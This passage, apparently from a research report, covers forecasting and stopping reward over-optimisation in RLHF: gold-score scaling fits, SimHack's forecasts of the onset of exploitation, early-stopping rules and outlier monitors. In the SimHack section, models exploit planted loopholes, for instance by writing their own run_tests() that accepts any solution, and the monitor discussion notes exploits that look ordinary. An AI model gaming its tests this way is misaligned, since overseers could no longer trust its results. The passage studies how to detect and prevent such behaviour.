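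Even a ranking by gold score depends on which gold score the developer uses. Weng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with three different rewards: a reward model, a judge with a rubric and a judge without one. The model trained with the reward model had the highest average over three benchmarks, at 32.0, compared with 27.0 for the judge with a rubric and 24.5 for the judge without one. But on IFBench, which uses programs to check whether a model follows instructions, training with the reward model lowered the score from 29.2 to 26.9, while training with the judges raised it to 33.1 with a rubric and 32.9 without.

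## What could be fitted or reported instead?

A sigmoid can't describe a gold score that peaks, so the obvious remedy is to fit a curve that can. Fitting one requires gold scores from early in the run, and developers who have them could also use them to decide when to stop training.

### Two curves instead of one

The gold-score law relates quality to the drift distance d, but developers budget in compute. They can relate quality to compute with two fits, one of gold score against drift and one of drift against compute. Logging drift takes little compute, because it requires only the starting model's probabilities for responses the run has already produced. The drift curve can therefore use hundreds of measurements even when the budget allows only ten gold scores.

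The PPO formula is easy to fit. Dividing it by d gives

gold / d = α − β ln d,

which is a straight line in ln d, so ordinary linear regression finds both parameters. In the earlier worked example, with α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gold score peaks at d = 10.3. If a developer knows the score at d = 1 exactly and the score at d = 5 to within 0.05, the formula puts the peak between 9.6 and 11.1. With a second measurement at d = 2 instead of d = 5, the range was 7 to 16.

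This precision depends on having the right formula. The best-of-n formula, d(α − βd), drawn through the same two points, peaks at d = 4.6, which would mean the run is already past its peak. A third measurement at d = 3 would distinguish the formulas here, because the PPO formula gives 2.01 and the best-of-n formula 2.28. The difference can be less clear in real data, as in the DPO runs of Rafailov and colleagues, where both formulas fitted about equally well.

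The drift curve also adds error. Suppose d is 1 after 500 GPU-hours and 2 after 1,500. A power law through these points has an exponent of 0.63 and reaches d = 10.3 at about 20,000 GPU-hours. With the same starting point and an exponent of 0.70, it reaches that value at 14,000.

Two fits are most useful when several recipes share one gold curve, as the PPO runs of Noukhovitch and colleagues roughly did. A developer could then measure that curve once, with the fastest-drifting recipe, and forecast the other recipes from their drift logs alone.

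The shortcut fails across different optimisers, which Gao and colleagues found to increase KL at different rates. Best-of-n only picks among responses that the starting model already writes, so its KL grows with the logarithm of n. PPO moves the model a little further at every step. If a recipe also shifts the model from British to American spelling, KL rises while the proxy and gold scores stay the same, and the peak appears at a larger d. A small, targeted change can instead alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL. Recipes with different losses therefore need separate gold curves. When they share a reward model, the proxy score may be a better horizontal axis than d, since PPO and best-of-n looked more alike when plotted against it.

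### Formulas that can turn down

Another option is to keep compute on the horizontal axis and use a more flexible formula. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws smoothly end to end. With a single break at x₁, their formula is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/x₁)^(1/f))^(−c₁f),

where x is compute, y is the score and f controls how sharp the break is. If a = 0, c₀ = −0.7 and c₁ = 1.2, the score rises as x^0.7 well before the break and falls as x^(−0.5) well after it.

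Caballero and colleagues compared this formula with four older ones, none of which can produce a curve that turns down. It gave the best extrapolations on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. It also extrapolated several curves from game-playing agents and cases of double descent, where performance worsens with scale before improving again. With enough breaks, the formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so only its extrapolations count as evidence for it.

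Data from before a break are of little use for predicting what follows it. For example, the curve above with f = 0.5 can be compared with one that has c₁ = 0.6 and so keeps rising slowly. Their scores differ by 0.3% at a tenth of the break's compute and by 3% at a third. At three times the break's compute, one score is half the other.

Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained models to add four-digit numbers. The break came at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate accurately only when the fit included points from at least 720 examples, even though each point was an average of more than 1,000 training runs. If the gold score behaves similarly, a developer would have to train well past the break to fit it, and would already have recorded the peak by then.

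In later work, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, report that curves that change direction always seem to follow a simpler pattern, the sum of an improving term and a worsening one. For a score where lower is better, such as the shortfall from full marks, this is

y = b x^(−c) + g x^h,

which is lowest at x = (bc/(gh))^(1/(c + h)). It has fewer parameters, but early data still leave the turning point open. With b = 1, c = 0.3, g = 0.01 and h = 0.6, the best point is x = 77. With b = 0.99, c = 0.332, g = 0.02 and the same h, it is x = 35. Between x = 1 and x = 10 the two curves are never more than about 0.012 apart.

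Runs at other scales can supply the missing information. The 2026 formula fits several variables at once, such as model size, amount of data and learning rate, so runs that turn early can help locate the bend in a run that has not turned yet. For a learned reward, a natural second variable is the size of the reward model. β falls logarithmically with that size, and Gao and colleagues used this trend to predict peak gold scores. In an invented example, α is 1, and β is 0.5 for a reward model with 30 million parameters and 0.4 for one with 300 million. The trend then gives β = 0.3 at 3 billion. The gold scores peak at drifts of d = 2.7, 4.5 and 10.3, so both small runs pass their peaks with less than half the drift of the large one. The forecast is sensitive to small errors in β. If the second β is really 0.41, the trend gives 0.32 at 3 billion and a peak at d = 8.4.

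The amount of preference data could be used in the same way, but Aouad and colleagues found that √(log M) and log M fit almost equally well, and the choice between them matters more for a forecast than for a fit. If a developer measures the rise in peak height from 600 to 6,000 comparisons, the predicted further rise from 6,000 to 300,000 is 1.4 times the measured one under √(log M) and 1.7 times under log M.

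### Forecasting when exploitation takes over

*SimHack*, posted in October 2026 by researchers at the University of Illinois and Google, forecasts t50 instead of a curve. t50 is the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit the reward. The runs used coding problems with planted loopholes. In one setup, the model is told that a function called run_tests() will check its solution but is never shown the function, so it can write its own version that accepts any solution.

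For each training prompt, the simulator stores the probabilities that a response is correct, exploits the loophole, or does neither. At each simulated step it draws responses from these probabilities, compares their rewards within the group as GRPO does, and adjusts the probabilities for that prompt and for others. The sizes of the adjustments come from real training runs. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a distribution of onset steps.

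The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and then forecast eight unseen recipes for a 4-billion model. The forecasts of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between forecast and actual onsets was 0.85. When they instead used five real runs of each recipe to predict five others, the error was 23.5% and the correlation 0.67. One of the eight recipes had zero error under both methods, probably because its runs never reached onset and were all given the final step as their value. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

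The ten small runs used about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for a single run of the larger model. The simulator also requires an estimate of the larger model's behaviour before training, which the researchers obtained from 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems.

The same starting model reached onset at very different times under different recipes, and a model that exploited the loophole more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. More responses per prompt brought onset forward, probably because larger groups are more likely to contain a rare exploit. If 1% of responses exploit the loophole, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of containing one that does, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. Presenting easy problems first also led to earlier onset than many other orders. Four problem orders chosen with the simulator's help delayed onset by 97% on average relative to four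 ordinary ones.

Applying this to a learned reward would require a gold judge to mark which responses earned undeserved credit, because a judge's errors are harder to label than planted exploits, which a program could recognise. Onset can also come well after the peak in quality. Suppose the average quality of honest answers improves from 0.60 to 0.66 while the share of exploiting answers, each worth 0, grows from 2% to 20%. Overall average quality then falls from 0.59 to 0.53 long before t50.

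### Stopping on an outside signal

A developer who grades checkpoints anyway can stop training when quality falls, without a forecast. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for companies that run many training jobs on shared processors. The rule ends a job when an outside evaluation score falls twice in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint.

All of Zhang and colleagues' results come from a simulator with synthetic training curves. In 60% of the simulated RLHF jobs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined, while in the others it kept rising. The rule caught 99% of the declining jobs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Another rule, based on a plateau in training loss, caught only 38% of the declining jobs. The rule saved 24% of the planned compute when evaluations ran after every 5% of a job, but less than 1% when they ran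 after every 30%. Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is a replay of real training logs.

The simulated declines were also large, between 0.10 and 0.30, whereas the gold score in the medical run of Yang and colleagues fell by about 0.03. When changes are small and there are many checkpoints, the rule would often be triggered by chance. If true quality is flat and the measurement errors are independent, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order. Over ten checkpoints, the chance of at least one such sequence is 77%. A slowly improving run would have nearly the same risk. A safer rule would also require the latest score to be below the best one by more than the measurement error.

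Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a signal that needs no judge during training. They train a reward model to compress each response into a short list of numbers, with a penalty for keeping information that does not help predict preferences. The signal is how far each new response lies from the starting model's responses in this compressed space.

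Their measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much responses normally vary in each direction. Suppose the starting model's responses have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, independent direction. A response 2 away from the average in the first direction has a squared distance of 4, while one only 0.5 away in the second has a squared distance of 25. About 1% of normally distributed responses would exceed 9.2, so with that cutoff only the second response counts as an outlier.

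In training against a standard reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Most of the outliers were responses that GPT-4 had marked as repetitive, overcautious or off topic. Miao and colleagues used the share of outliers to decide when to stop a run of Llama2-7B. On two sets of prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, the stopped model did better than models trained to the end against the standard reward model, with or without a KL penalty.

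The monitor has to be the special reward model, because outliers in a standard reward model's internal representation did not reliably mark hacked responses. It also detects whether a response is unfamiliar rather than whether it is bad, so it could miss an exploit that looks like ordinary writing or flag an unusual answer that is better than the usual ones.

Neither stopping method can rank recipes before the runs reach their peaks. But developers can use stopped runs to report each recipe's best gold score and the compute used to reach it.

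### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also move the peak by retraining the reward model on fresh responses during the run. The earlier formula of Gao and colleagues for k rounds comes from adding up k equal stages, each of which covers a drift of d/k:

k × (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k.

Retraining therefore adds βd ln k to the gold score. With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, a single reward model gives a gold score of 3.1, four rounds (k = 4) add 4.2 to that, and each further doubling of k adds 2.1.

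The formula assumes that α and β are constant and that drift adds up across rounds. It must also fail for large k, because βd ln k has no upper limit. In this example, it exceeds the bound of Aouad and colleagues for normally distributed rewards once k is above about 40. Gao and colleagues left experiments with several rounds to future work.

When the reward model is retrained during a run, the gold score climbs quickly after each retraining and slows down before the next, so a single curve doesn't describe the whole run. A sigmoid fitted to the first round predicts a ceiling that the second round may pass. The proxy score also changes scale at each retraining.

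It is better to report the gold gain per round. Under the two assumptions, four rounds that each cover a drift of 2.5 would add 1.8 apiece. If the measured gains are instead 1.8, 1.3 and 0.9, the assumptions do not hold, and the shrinking gains help the developer decide whether another round is worth the labelling cost.

### An experiment to compare the methods

The evidence above does not show which method best ranks recipes from early data when the reward is learned. A feasible direct test would apply eight recipes to the same 4-billion-parameter model, using the same prompts and one fixed reward model. The recipes should differ in choices that may behave differently with a learned reward, such as the loss function, division by the group's spread, batch size and length control.

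Each recipe needs several runs with different random seeds. In the SimHack experiments, even five real runs of a recipe predicted the next five only moderately well. Before starting these runs, researchers should use a pilot run to check that the gold score peaks well before the planned end of training. If it doesn't, they can make the reward model smaller or train it on fewer comparisons.

| Item | Amount |
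|---|---|
| Runs | 8 recipes × 5 seeds = 40 |
| Checkpoints per run | 30 (every 20 steps, up to step 600) |
| Responses graded per checkpoint | 1,000 held-out prompts × 2 = 2,000 |
| Gold judgements in total | 2.4 million |
| Judging cost at 1 cent each | $24,000 |
| Training compute at 0.25 GPU-hours per step | 6,000 GPU-hours |

The price per judgement is an assumption, and the compute per step comes from SimHack's runs with a model of the same size. Longer responses would raise both. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, training would cost $12,000, half as much as the judging. To check whether the ranking depends on the judge, a second gold judge from another company could regrade a tenth of the checkpoints for $2,400.

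This many judgements should be enough to detect a small decline. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and responses to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. If both checkpoints answer the same prompts, and quality changes about equally on all of them, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.006. A fall of 0.03, as in the medical run, would be easy to detect. To avoid overstating the peak, the researchers should use half of the prompts to pick each run's best checkpoint and the other half to measure its score.

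The researchers would then give each forecasting method only the early data, up to the same number of GPU-hours for every recipe. Three cutoffs, near steps 100, 200 and 300, would show how quickly the forecasts improve. The researchers would record every forecast before looking at the later scores. The methods would be a sigmoid fitted to the proxy score, a sigmoid fitted to the gold score, the pair of drift curves, and the sum of an improving and a worsening term. A simple baseline would rank the recipes by their latest gold score.

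The results that matter for each method are the error in peak height, the ratio of forecast to actual compute at the peak, and the rank correlation between the forecast and actual order of the recipes. The sigmoid fitted to the proxy score can be compared with the other methods only on rank correlation, because the proxy and gold scores have different scales. If a run or forecast has no peak, the researchers can use the last step as the peak's position. They should calculate the rank correlation once for peak height and once for the gold score at a fixed budget, since the two orders can differ.

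With eight recipes, a random ordering reaches a rank correlation of 0.64 about one time in twenty, so a useful method has to score clearly higher. It also has to beat the baseline of ranking the recipes by their latest gold scores. If it doesn't, developers can skip the curve fitting and put the effort into better judging.
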